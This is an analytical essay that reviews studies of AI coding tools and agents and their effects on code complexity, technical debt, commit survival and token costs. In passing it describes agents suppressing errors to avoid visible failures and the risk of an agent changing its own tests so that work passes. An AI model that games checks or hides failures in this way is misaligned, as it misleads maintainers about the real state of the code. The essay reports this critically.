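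The comparison projects should plausibly have changed in the same way as the adopters would have without Cursor. The researchers took a large sample of GitHub projects and estimated how likely each was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and history, including monthly activity over the previous six months. They then matched each adopter with three projects that had a similar estimated likelihood and the same main programming language, but never adopted Cursor. Some adopters shared a match, which left 1,380 comparison projects. After some exclusions, the main analysis covered 801 adopters and 1,172 comparison projects.

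The matches weren't perfect. Just before adoption, the adopters averaged 1,057 stars and the comparison projects 335. Difference-in-differences can tolerate a gap like this, but it assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount on average if nobody had adopted Cursor. Nobody can check this assumption directly, but the researchers compared the groups' trends in the months before adoption and found no significant divergence on any of their five measures.

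That is reassuring, but it can't rule out another cause that arose at the same time as adoption. For example, a team might start using Cursor because it is about to rewrite its product, and would have added a lot of code anyway.

Developers on the comparison projects may also have used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, which often leave no trace. The results therefore estimate the effect of adding Cursor to the tools developers already used, and a comparison with projects that used no AI might give different results.

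### Lasting complexity and a brief burst of speed

He et al. tracked the projects until August 2025. They measured quality with SonarQube, Sonar's code analysis tool, which adds up complexity across the whole codebase.

| Measure | Average change after adoption | 95% interval | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | −6% to +12% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | +4% to +58% | Yes |
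| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18% to +44% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | −2% to +17% | No |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | +27% to +57% | Yes |

The gains in speed were concentrated in the first two months after projects adopted Cursor. In the first month, developers made 55.4% more commits and added 281.3% more lines of code than the researchers would have expected without Cursor. In the second month, the increases were 14.5% and 48.4%. After that, neither measure showed a significant gain, but warnings and code complexity stayed high.

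The first-month spike is probably a little inflated. Adding the instruction file is a commit, so every adopting project had at least one active developer that month, while a comparison project might have had none. When the researchers looked only at months with at least one commit, or at least ten, they found the same pattern with smaller effects.

Most of the additional warnings after projects adopted Cursor were about things that make code unpleasant to read rather than things that make it fail. This comparison is only descriptive, because the researchers couldn't recover every warning or compare the adopters with other projects. Warnings about naming conventions increased the most, from about 12 new ones per project per month to 33. Warnings about leftover code, complicated functions and poor style also increased a lot. Warnings about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7, and security warnings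 from 1.8 to 3.8.

The quality results also depend on the statistical method. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other standard versions of difference-in-differences. One gave smaller but still significant increases of 18.5% in warnings and 26.0% in complexity. The other estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averages the results. It showed 10.5% fewer warnings and 3.8% less complexity, though neither change was significant.

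He and colleagues suggest that the last method may have missed a real effect because many of the monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects. But small groups can't fully explain the difference, because the method's 95% interval for complexity, about −23% to +20%, excludes the main estimate of 41.6%. The difference may also arise because this method adjusts only for what projects were like before adoption, while the others also adjust for later changes, such as growth in the codebase. The researchers have reasonable grounds for preferring their main method, but they advise caution about the quality results. The evidence for a short burst of speed is stronger because all three methods show it.

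### How much complexity slows later work

If complexity makes code harder to change, developers should add less code to a project after it becomes more complex. He et al. tested this with a separate model that links each project's complexity in one month to the number of lines added in the next.

Complexity could affect how much code a project produces, but writing a lot of code also makes a project more complex. To deal with this, the model predicts current complexity from its levels two and three months earlier, then relates the predicted values to later output. This works only if, after accounting for the model's other variables, earlier complexity affects output solely through current complexity.

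The model gives a coefficient of −0.718. If both complexity and lines added are in logarithms, as they are in the main analysis, this is an elasticity, meaning that it relates percentage changes:

later output ÷ original output = (new complexity ÷ original complexity)^−0.718

The model implies that after the average rise in complexity, 41.6%, developers would later add about 22% fewer lines than they otherwise would have, because 1.416^−0.718 is about 0.78.

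If the coefficient is an elasticity, doubling complexity would cut output by about 39%, since 2^−0.718 is about 0.61. The paper's text gives 64.5%, which doesn't follow from that reading. But He and colleagues do treat the coefficient as an elasticity when they calculate how far complexity would have to rise to cancel out Cursor's speed advantage. They estimate that Cursor multiplies the number of lines added by about 2.84, so complexity would have to reach 4.28 times its original level, a rise of about 330%. The 39% figure is consistent with this calculation, so it is probably right.

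Even the 22% may be too high. The model compares projects with equally large codebases, so the calculation assumes that none of the added complexity came simply from codebases growing. Larger codebases explained most of the extra warnings, and Cursor had no significant effect on warnings once the model accounted for size. It still raised complexity, but by 9%, which implies only about 6% fewer lines. But the model takes the previous month's complexity as given, so the 9% effect could build up over several months. The slowdown could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 22%.

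Lines added is also a poor measure of how easily people can change a program. Someone who spends a month simplifying a tangled module may add almost no lines yet make the project much easier to work on. Borg and colleagues timed developers and found no slowdown, though only for one round of changes. In contrast, He and colleagues could observe effects that take longer to develop, but they had to infer how hard the code was to work on from developers' output.

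### Why the speed may have faded

In their abstract, He and colleagues call the rise in warnings and complexity a major factor in the long-term slowdown. Their results give this claim limited support. Complexity would have to rise about eight times as much as it did on average to cancel Cursor's speed advantage, yet the speed gain disappeared within two months. In their discussion, they acknowledge that this mechanism probably isn't enough on its own to explain the slowdown.

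The researchers think many developers may have stopped using Cursor. A developer might try it on easy tasks, get frustrated when it struggles with a difficult bug, and go back to working as before. The instruction file would still be in the project, so the researchers would still count the project as using Cursor.

Some evidence supports this. Edits to the Cursor instructions are a fairly good sign that people were still using the tool, and developers continued to work faster in months when someone made such edits. However, people are also more likely to edit the instructions when they are doing a lot of work on the project, so the edits may be a sign of general activity.

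If people stopped using Cursor, we can learn little from the disappearing speed gain about developers who kept using it. But the code Cursor wrote would stay in the project, along with its complexity, and the developers would have to maintain it without Cursor. The increases in warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited the instructions made at least 80% of the commits, which is consistent with Cursor having caused the complexity.

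Companies might see a different pattern. Their developers may have to keep using a tool they dislike, which would prolong any speed gain and any growth in complexity. Companies are also more likely to require reviews and tests that catch problems early. He and colleagues think both differences are plausible but had no company data to test them.

### Agents and the files that instruct them

Much of the Cursor data comes from a time when developers still supervised the tool closely. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), Agarwal, He and Vasilescu applied the same method to agents that submit whole pull requests, such as Codex, Devin and Claude Code. They dated adoption by a project's first pull request from an agent, which for most projects came in mid-2025. All three researchers also worked on the Cursor study, so this is not an independent check.

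In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI editor use, adopting agents increased commits by 36.3% and added lines by 76.6%. In 117 projects that already used an AI editor, neither increased significantly. Complexity rose in both groups, by 34.9% and 42.9% respectively. Warnings rose by 17.7% and 19.0%, though the second increase wasn't statistically significant. Projects that already used AI therefore seem to have become more complex without gaining much development speed.

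The parallel-trends assumption looks weaker here. In the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the first pull request from an agent. Agents can't have caused that, so they may not have caused all of the later increase either. The earlier tools might have contributed, or the projects might have been starting to grow rapidly. Agarwal and colleagues call such differences concerning, although they don't see a consistent divergence before adoption.

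Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, reanalysed these data to see whether files of written instructions for agents made a difference. These files might describe a project's structure, set naming rules or list checks for the agent to run. Among projects that had not used an AI editor before, complexity rose 53% in those without such files and 27% in those with them. Warnings rose 24% without the files and 14% with them.

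These files record what developers want from a program, so they might reduce what Storey calls intent debt. But teams that write them may also review code more carefully, and some teams may have added the files only after adopting agents. The two complexity estimates are also imprecise enough that chance could explain the gap between them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test.

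In a separate set of company projects, developers had never changed 73.8% of the AI instruction files after first adding them. Some of those files may not have needed changes, but others are probably out of date, like the wiki that misled an engineer at Amazon. An agent that follows an outdated rule could repeat the same mistake throughout a program.

If instruction files do help, the Cursor study may understate the problem for projects without them. He and colleagues could identify adopters only by these files, so every adopter in the study had at least one.

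### When growth looks like improvement

SonarQube's complexity score doesn't capture how the major parts of a program fit together. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) examines this structure in 151 Java projects, 74 of which had adopted agentic tools. It counts architectural smells, such as groups of packages that depend on one another in a circle and single components that do too much. These can make it hard to change one part of a program without affecting others.

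The number of code smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% after adoption, but the total number hardly changed while the codebases grew by 12.8%. If a program has 30 smells in 10,000 lines and an agent adds 2,000 lines without creating new ones, the rate falls from 3 to 2.5 per thousand even though all 30 smells remain.

This is still fairly good news for AI-assisted development, because the projects gained a lot of code with no clear increase in architectural problems. The result suggests more complexity within functions doesn't necessarily damage a program's overall structure. However, Larsen and Moghaddam followed projects for only six months after adoption, and they note that the number of smells might catch up with the amount of code later.

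A rate per thousand lines is useful to a developer fixing one function, because the difficulty depends mostly on how tangled the nearby code is. A team that has to understand the whole system also has to read the additional lines, even if they are tidy, as in the very large solution from Borg and colleagues' experiment.

Project size may matter too. *GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) examined three kinds of technical debt in 1,091 open-source Python projects. It used an interrupted time series, a method that looks for a change in a trend after an event, in this case the spread of generative AI. Code debt usually means problems in individual lines and functions, design debt means problems in how classes and functions divide the work, and architectural debt means problems in how the major parts of a program depend on one another.

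In small and medium projects, code debt began to build up faster. In large projects, code debt stayed stable and architectural debt fell faster than before, but design debt increased. This may be because large projects have stricter reviews, which catch messy functions more reliably than poor design decisions.

The result for small projects fits the Cursor study well, since half of its adopters had three contributors or fewer. The result for large projects suggests that Cursor's average effect may poorly predict its effect on big, established systems. The fall in architectural debt is harder to interpret. When researchers measure debt relative to the amount of code, growth alone can lower it, as it did in the Java projects. An interrupted time series can also reflect other changes that happened around the same time.

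### More review for experienced developers

Cleaning up contributions before merging them can keep a project's code in good condition, so quality scores may look stable even while the people who know the system best do more of this work. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this pattern in open-source projects owned by Microsoft.

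GitHub Copilot had a limited release in June 2021, with official support for only five programming languages. Xu and colleagues compared projects written mainly in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++, from July 2020 to July 2022. They couldn't see who used Copilot, so they treated work in a supported language as a sign that developers might have had access to it.

In the projects with supported languages, developers added 17.7% more lines and submitted 4.3% more pull requests. Contributors also made 2.4% more commits to their pull requests after submitting them, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of pull requests. Xu and colleagues treat this rework as a sign of technical debt. That is debatable, because a team that fixes a problem before accepting the code has avoided a debt. Still, the rework took up some of the time saved in writing code.

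The quarter of contributors who had made the most commits before Copilot reviewed 6.5% more pull requests afterwards and made 19% fewer commits, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. The experienced contributors probably held what Naur called the theory of the program, and they were spending more of their time reviewing other people's code.

It is less clear that the additional reviews caused the drop in their own coding. Xu and colleagues calculate that each experienced contributor did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. Ten reviews would have to take a very long time to displace that much work. Some experienced developers may have moved to other projects or combined their work into fewer, larger commits. People selected for being unusually active also tend to become less active later, while inactive people tend to do more. Comparing them with equally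 active contributors in other programming languages should remove most of this effect if the two groups were otherwise similar.

The study also covers a tool that suggested a few lines at a time, well before agents could submit whole features. Agents can produce far more code per reviewer, so the burden on experienced developers could now be much heavier, or it could be lighter where agents do the first round of review. Either way, a shift from writing to reviewing needn't reduce a team's understanding, as long as reviewers have time to read what they approve.

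## What became of 300,000 AI-written commits

The Cursor study added up warnings and complexity across whole projects, so it couldn't show which changes added them or whether anyone later removed them. To find out, researchers have to follow individual commits, the saved sets of changes that make up a project's history. Each commit has an author's name and a short message, and anyone with access to the history can compare the code just before and after it.

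*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin. The commits came from 6,299 GitHub projects, each with at least 100 stars.

### Tracing a problem to a commit

The researchers recognised AI commits by the traces that the tools leave. Some agents commit under their own account or email address, and some tools name themselves as co-author in the commit message. Two of the researchers checked 100 commits by hand and confirmed the label on all 99 that were still available.

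A correctly labelled commit can still include code that a person wrote. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) audited 325 pull requests with similar labels. An agent made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person both contributed in 22%, and a person did everything in 6%. The rest were unclear.

Liu and colleagues then ran static analysis tools on each changed file, before and after the commit. If a warning appeared only in the later version, on a line the commit had changed, they counted it as an issue the commit had introduced. They covered Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and left out tests and documentation. Finally, they looked for each of these warnings in the project's latest version, using nearby code to recognise any that had moved.

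One example comes from Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages. Devin changed a function to pass along a value called `cache`, which the function had never defined. Python would stop with an error whenever that line ran. The warning first appeared after Devin's commit, so the issue came from that commit. A maintainer removed the undefined value 42 days later, and the issue no longer appears in the latest version.

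Another issue is still in the code. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit to a search tool, so the program may wait forever if the server never replies.

### What the commits added and removed

The AI commits introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security problems. But only 27,677 of the commits, or 9.1%, introduced any issue. Liu and colleagues give a rate for each assistant, ranging from 17.4% for GitHub Copilot to 29.1% for Gemini. These rates and the 9.1% can't cover the same set of commits, because an overall rate can't be lower than every rate that goes into it.

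Commits that introduced issues introduced 17.5 each on average. The total therefore depends heavily on a minority of commits and is a poor measure of a typical one.

AI commits also removed 439,817 code smells, about 7,000 more than they added. They did worse on serious problems, adding more errors than they removed and about 1.5 times as many security problems. The method favors AI because it counted a new warning only if it was on a changed line, but counted a vanished warning as fixed wherever it had been. An agent that replaced a messy function therefore got credit for removing every warning in the old one, even if nobody had set out to fix them. Still, the figures give little reason to think these commits left the projects with many more code smells.

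### Old problems and growing totals

Of the 464,900 issues the researchers could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The last column of this table divides the surviving issues by the number of commits from the same period.

| Time since the commit | Commits | Issues tracked | Share surviving | Surviving issues per 100 commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 17,612 | 21,421 | 22.8% | 28 |
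| 6–9 months | 56,955 | 89,135 | 19.4% | 30 |
| 3–6 months | 79,986 | 111,551 | 28.2% | 39 |
| Less than 3 months | 147,979 | 242,793 | 21.3% | 35 |

More than half of the issues were less than three months old. They survived at about the same rate as the oldest issues, even though developers had had less time to fix them. Perhaps developers fix most problems quickly or not at all.

It would be wrong to say that developers fixed the other 77% of issues. Liu and colleagues searched every branch of each project, and branches are parallel copies where developers try things out. Some issues may have been in work that never reached the main version, and the method would presumably count those as gone. It also counts an issue as resolved if someone deletes the whole file.

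The researchers' manual check of 99 issues adds to the uncertainty. About 14% were false alarms, and the survival label was wrong for about 15%. Their reported accuracy figures also imply that 48 of the 99 had survived, roughly twice the 22.7% rate in the full data. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the sample gave small commits more weight, issues in a typical commit may survive more often than the overall rate suggests, with a few enormous commits pulling that rate down.

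The number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Liu and colleagues present this as a growing burden, but most of the growth comes from AI tools writing more commits. The most recent three months had 2.6 times as many commits and three times as many surviving issues as the period six to nine months back, so the number of surviving issues per 100 commits rose only from 30 to 35. Maintainers still have to deal with the total, and a much larger amount of slightly worse code could overwhelm them.

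An issue's survival also doesn't show that it does any harm. Developers may leave a minor issue alone for years because fixing it isn't worth the time. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing documents, a maintainer removed a harmless unused variable the day after Claude introduced it, while the Firecrawl error, which could stop the program, lasted 42 days. Automated checks probably flagged the variable at once, but the faulty line in Firecrawl caused trouble only when someone ran it.

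The most common smell is more concerning: code that catches almost any error, whatever its cause. AI commits added it in 41,374 places. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving copies of web pages, Claude Code wrote a passage that ignored every error while loading stored information. Someone fixed it within hours. If it had stayed, the program could have lost information without any message to help a maintainer find the problem.

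### Human code as a yardstick

Liu and colleagues didn't compare AI commits with human ones. They argue that developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so a supposedly human group would contain an unknown amount of AI code. That is a good reason for caution, but without a comparison nobody can say whether 22.7% is high. They cite earlier work in which smells in handwritten code also persisted for a long time.

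Comparisons of code quality tend to favour human-written code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, describes a study that compared Java from four AI models with professional reference solutions. Code from every model had more smells than the reference solutions, and the gap grew as tasks got harder. The models included the original Codex and Falcon, which are far behind current ones.

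Software Improvement Group, which sells software assessments, reports in *State of Software 2026* that AI-generated code in large companies scores lower on maintainability than human-written code and has about twice as many security violations. It classed only 1.9% of companies' production code as AI-generated, and that share may come from unusual projects or from people who did little to hide their use of AI.

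AI-written commits look better on measures of what happens after they are made. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared AI and human commits within the same projects. Developers reverted, or undid, Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. When people fixed a bug, the previous commit to the same file was by an AI agent less often than chance would predict. But that previous commit may not have caused the bug, and people may give agents safer work.

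Rahman and colleagues tested whether agent code is "disposable", meaning that developers merge it quickly and soon have to rewrite it. They followed 648,959 lines of code in 215 projects to see how soon someone changed or deleted them. At any given time after merging, agent lines were about 17% less likely to change than human lines in the same project. That figure gives every pull request equal weight. When every line counted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated the result and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

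The same researchers later tried 88 versions of the analysis in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*. For assistants that a developer supervises, mainly Copilot, the code nearly always lasted at least as long as human code. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 versions showed people changing its code sooner than human code when the researchers treated each line as separate evidence. That assumption makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because one commit can reformat a thousand lines at once. Once the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 versions showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

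They also re-examined a study by Xia and Miller, which found that agent code lasted about as long as human code but needed more bug fixes. The first result held up in a similar analysis of their own data, but the second depended on how they decided whether a change was a bug fix.

Long-lived code can still be hard to maintain. A team may leave code alone because it works well, or because nobody understands it and everyone is afraid to change it. Storey lists this kind of reluctance as a warning sign of cognitive debt. Lines survive in both cases, so these results are better evidence against constant rewriting than against comprehension debt.

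### Giving agents old problems to solve

Researchers can get a cleaner human comparison by using code from before AI tools could write much of it. In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to do this with 450 mature open-source projects and about 628,000 issue tickets, which are requests to fix or add something.

The researchers will choose tickets that people resolved before 2021 and restore each project to its state just before the fix. An AI agent will get the ticket and the old code, but not the human fix or the project's later history, and will write its own fix. The researchers will then compare the two fixes on measures such as duplication, complexity and code smells. They also plan to compare how quickly technical debt grows from one release to the next, and expect it to grow faster with agents.

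This paper is a registered report, which means the researchers published their plan before they had results, so it has no findings across releases yet.

The design is promising because the person and the agent work on the same problem in the same code, which addresses the objection that people give agents different tasks. However, the old fixes have been public for years, so the models may have learned some of them in training, and hiding the project's history won't undo that. If every agent fix starts from code that people wrote, the comparison across releases will add up separate fixes without showing how an agent handles its own earlier work. Pan and colleagues found that agents struggled with their own code mainly when it already contained faults, and this design could miss that problem.

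### A trend across 623 million changes

GitClear instead looks at how coding in general has changed. With the software company GitKraken, it analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. GitClear has a commercial interest in finding a problem, because it sells code analytics and its page *Best Free Developer-Friendly Analytics* offers to show customers how much duplication AI assistants are adding to their code.

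The 81% rise in duplication is in repeated passages of at least five meaningful lines. The 70% fall in code reuse is a fall in moved code, which developers often produce when they rework existing code so other parts of the program can share it. LeadDev reports that updates to code untouched for more than a year, which GitClear calls legacy refactoring, fell by 74%. New code also made 35% fewer calls to other functions. William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, thinks AI tends to build a new package for each request, leaving teams with several slightly different versions of the same thing.

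These changes would make a program harder to understand as a whole, even if each part were easy to read, because a developer working on one version may not know that the others exist. But a fall in legacy refactoring could partly reflect a boom in new projects, which have no year-old code to update.

AI-assisted commits made up about a quarter of the total, so they probably don't explain the whole 70% fall in moved code. If they had contained no moved code, the other commits hadn't changed, and all commits were similar in size, moved code would have fallen by only about 25%. So either AI-assisted commits were much larger, or many developers used AI without GitClear detecting it, or people also changed how they wrote code themselves. Layoffs and pressure to ship could have contributed to a change in how people wrote code, but the data don't include either.

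GitClear has acknowledged similar problems in other work. In *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output*, Harding (2026) warns that senior engineers and fast-moving startups are often the first to adopt AI, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the tool from the effect of who uses it. A startup in a hurry might well have copied code and neglected old modules in 2019 too. The same report lists benefits of AI, including more test code. Harding also told LeadDev that the slower rise in duplication was encouraging.

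The findings of GitClear and of Liu and colleagues agree most clearly on hidden errors. GitClear found 47% more code that suppresses signs of unexpected input, and catching errors too broadly was the most common issue in Liu's data. Harding points out that maintainers must later work out which safeguards someone added for a reason and which the AI added to avoid a visible failure. This is a form of intent debt, and it makes the next fault harder to diagnose. The evidence on duplication is less consistent, since the Cursor study found no significant increase in the share of duplicated lines.

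### A comparison under the same deadline

None of these datasets records how much time developers had. A hurried person may write worse code than a careful person with an agent, so comparing AI commits with an average human commit can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of time pressure.

A fair test would take similar tasks from the same projects and randomly assign developers to work with or without AI. Within each group, a random half would get a generous deadline and the rest a tight one. Reviewers would assess all the code by the same process, without knowing who or what had written it. Several months later, other developers would change the code. The researchers would count problems per finished task, because counting them per line would favor whoever wrote the most code.

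Here is how invented results from such a test might look, with the average number of hours that the later change takes:

| | Generous deadline | Tight deadline | Extra time after a tight deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| With AI | 10 | 16 | 6 |

In this example, AI does no harm when developers have enough time, and rushing adds two hours even without AI. Rushing with AI adds another four hours, and critics of hurried AI coding would need to find that additional increase. If rushing added two hours in both rows, deadlines would be bad for maintenance, but AI wouldn't make them worse.

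Such a test would be expensive, and METR has already had trouble finding developers who will work without AI. A company could run a smaller version in which everyone uses AI and only the time for reading and review varies. That version couldn't compare AI-written code with handwritten code, but it could show how much later work an extra hour of reading saves.

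## Whether agents can maintain code that people do not understand

Comprehension debt harms a firm when a person has to understand the code to change it. If an agent can read and repair an unfamiliar program for a few dollars, people may never need to understand it. A firm that skipped reading the code to ship before a rival would then have saved time, and its poor understanding would not make later changes slower or riskier.

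Agents have already done impressive work on programs they didn't write. *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026) describes a group that took three days to build a working copy of the GNU Cobol compiler in 70,000 lines of Rust. Companies have since had agents rewrite much larger programs.

### Working above the code

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Vivek Haldar argues that teams can benefit from losing track of their code. Haldar thinks they should treat this cognitive debt as a startup might treat technical debt, by asking how much risk they are taking and what they get for it.

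The next part of the argument is about abstraction, which lets people use something without thinking about how it works inside. Nobody writing an app in Python also keeps the compiler, the operating system and the processor in mind. They have to forget those layers to think clearly about the app, since a theory of a program "has to fit in a human brain". On this view, developers who stop reading code could still have a theory in Naur's sense, but it would be about what the system does. Haldar thinks that for some kinds of app, it already makes sense to keep the specification and regenerate the code when needed.

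Haldar concedes that most agent-written code has not reached that point yet. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a factory takes away the routine work that keeps operators in practice but still requires them to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Developers who supervise a nearly reliable agent are in much the same position. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who used AI ran into fewer errors and did worse on questions about debugging.

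The comparison with compilers also has a weakness that better agents won't remove. A programming language has exact rules, so there is usually a right answer about what a compiler should produce. Instructions in English leave gaps that an agent has to fill. The online shop described earlier holds large refunds for two days to check for fraud. An agent could maintain the refund code perfectly for years, but it can't work out from the code whether the company still wants the delay. Somebody has to decide what the system should do and check that it does so.

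The Cobol group had an easier problem than a firm building a new product, because it could use the old compiler as a reference for what the new one should do. In *Recent Changes*, Fowler (2026) summarises Matteo Vaccari's argument that developers become the customers of AI-written code. If the agent writes both the program and its tests, passing the tests is much less reassuring. Vaccari recommends tests that people can read, with the expected results stored as data, which makes it easier to stop an agent from changing them.

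This kind of checking is a large part of the work. A Thoughtworks report that Fowler covered in July 2026 concluded that verifying code, rather than generating it, is now the bottleneck. The engineer Cindy Sridharan uses 70% of her daily tokens to verify changes. Agents can do much of the verification, but they still need a standard for what counts as correct.

Haldar and the critics therefore both think people must understand something, but they disagree about whether that has to include the code. Whether people need to understand the code depends partly on how well agents can work with code that people would find difficult.

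### The same task in clean and messy code

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested this for Sonar in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, using the company's SonarQube tool to define clean code. They made two versions of each of six programs, because unrelated projects would also have differed in size, purpose and difficulty. Both versions behaved the same way and used the same outside packages, but one had far fewer SonarQube warnings.

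Agents made the pairs by adding duplication, dead code and tangled functions to three of Sonar's private programs and by cleaning up three public ones. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 trials in total. The instructions described what the program should do without naming any files, and the agent never saw the tests used to judge its work.

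| Type of task | Tasks | Tests passed, cleaner vs messier | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes across several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Changes in one dense method or class | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Control tasks in identical code | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75.0% |
| All tasks | 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

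The agent passed about 92% of the tests on either version. On cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back to files it had already edited about a third less often. (The 75% drop in the control tasks comes from just three rereadings.)

Refactoring helped most when it made the relevant code easy to find. In one program, the messy version handled dozens of cases in two very large functions, while the clean version used small, named functions. The agent could search the clean version for the name it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In another program, the clean-up added small functions around the difficult code but left that code unchanged, and the agent used 8% more input tokens.

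The average saving in input tokens is uncertain. Outside the control tasks, the cleaner version needed fewer input tokens in 16 tasks and more in 11, a split that could easily be due to chance. The 7.1% figure also gives more weight to tasks that use more tokens, and the median saving was 4.5%. Sonar's researchers acknowledge that they chose the programs and wrote the tasks. But the result for correctness doesn't help sell SonarQube, and it supports the view that messy code needn't stop an agent from finishing a single task.

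### Why CodeScene's figures are larger

CodeScene's own research found much bigger differences. *Unhealthy code is burning your token usage* reports that a model needed 35% more tokens for unhealthy Python code, 44% more for C++ and 45% more for Java. The company warns that teams may be using nearly twice as many tokens as necessary, which is more than these figures support.

CodeScene's method explains much of the gap. It gave a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30b, single files from programming competitions and asked it to write tests from one prompt. The model had to take in the whole file each time, whereas an agent in a large project can search for the part it needs. CodeScene also compared files scoring at least 9.8 out of 10 with files scoring below 6. These were different programs, not two versions of the same one.

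In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with agents using 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens to review code. CodeScene, which Tornhill founded, advertises savings of 22 to 35%. Both sets of figures can be right, because the typical unhealthy and healthy changes in the study were almost seven points apart. But the association disappeared once the researchers controlled for file length, so agents may use fewer tokens on healthier code mostly because the files are shorter.

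### Breaking up a 17,000-line file

An experiment at the software consultancy Thoughtworks fits that explanation. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes a 150,000-line application that agents wrote entirely. Edwards-Alexander almost never read the code, but once saw an edit to line 4,000 of a file scroll past on the screen. That file handled all the program's stored data and eventually grew to 17,155 lines.

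Edwards-Alexander had Claude refactor the file in small steps. After each step, a new agent made the same small change to the program and reported how much it had read, and its work was then discarded. A person would have learned the code on the first attempt and got faster, but each agent started with no memory of earlier attempts.

By the end, the agent needed an estimated 27,360 input tokens to make the change, 83% fewer than the original 159,564. The total amount of code was almost the same. Removing duplication in the early steps made little difference. Most of the reduction came in the final step, when splitting the code into smaller files let the agent read only what it needed.

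At the prices Edwards-Alexander used, this saved about 40 cents per change. The refactoring took at most five million tokens. If it took that many, about 38 similar changes would save as many tokens as it used. The test covered only one program, one kind of change and apparently one attempt per step, with token counts estimated from character counts. Even so, a drop this large in token use is unlikely to be noise.

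When Claude refactored the file, Edwards-Alexander had to tell it what was wrong, and it still skipped the most valuable step on its first pass. The application's development process already included a refactoring stage for agents, but no agent reduced the technical debt in this file until a person noticed it.

### A close look at one feature

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026) examines what an agent does to a program's design, which token counts don't show. Erik Doernenburg asked agents to add support for GitLab to CCMenu, a Mac application that displays whether automated software builds have succeeded. CCMenu could already read results from GitHub, a similar service.

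Both services accept requests with or without a token, a password-like string that gives access to private projects. CCMenu marks the token as optional, so the compiler makes programmers handle the case where there isn't one. The agent's new functions wrongly required a token. The compiler reported an error only when later code tried to call them without one.

Doernenburg pasted the error into the coding tool Windsurf and took its suggestion, which left the faulty functions alone and changed the code that called them to pass an empty string whenever there was no token. The program compiled and more or less worked. But an empty string now implicitly meant "no token", and every future caller would have to follow that convention. The proper fix was to add a question mark to each function's definition, marking the token as optional.

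The agents also proposed a cache that the program didn't need and wrote complicated logic for a problem that GitLab doesn't have. They rebuilt web addresses in several places instead of using CCMenu's existing functions and often left out a setting that developers rely on for testing. An experienced developer had to spot each of these problems because the code did what the feature required.

Doernenburg calls this an anecdote, and the tools are now old. Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the empty-string fix in mid-2025. Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code later needed less correction, so Doernenburg started using it regularly, though its code was still "by no means high quality". Current models may avoid these particular mistakes, but a team that judges a fix only by whether the error message goes away would still accept other bad fixes.

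### Agents that build on their own code

One awkward fix does little harm by itself. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to keep extending a program it wrote. It has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then has to support two more programming languages, then more complex searches, and eventually three further languages. An agent that built its first version around Python will have a lot to rewrite.

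The instructions specify only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the design. At each new stage, the agent keeps the code but loses the earlier conversation. Hidden tests check the new features and everything the program did before.

The researchers measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, and structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They gave each function a weight:

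weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that comes from functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and ten 25-line functions with a complexity of 4. The large function weighs 20 × √100 = 200. The small ones weigh 4 × √25 = 20 each, or 200 in total, so erosion is 200 / 400 = 50%.

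Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Across all stages, erosion averaged 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion also rose over time in 53% of those projects, so the problem seems to be common but worse in agents' code.

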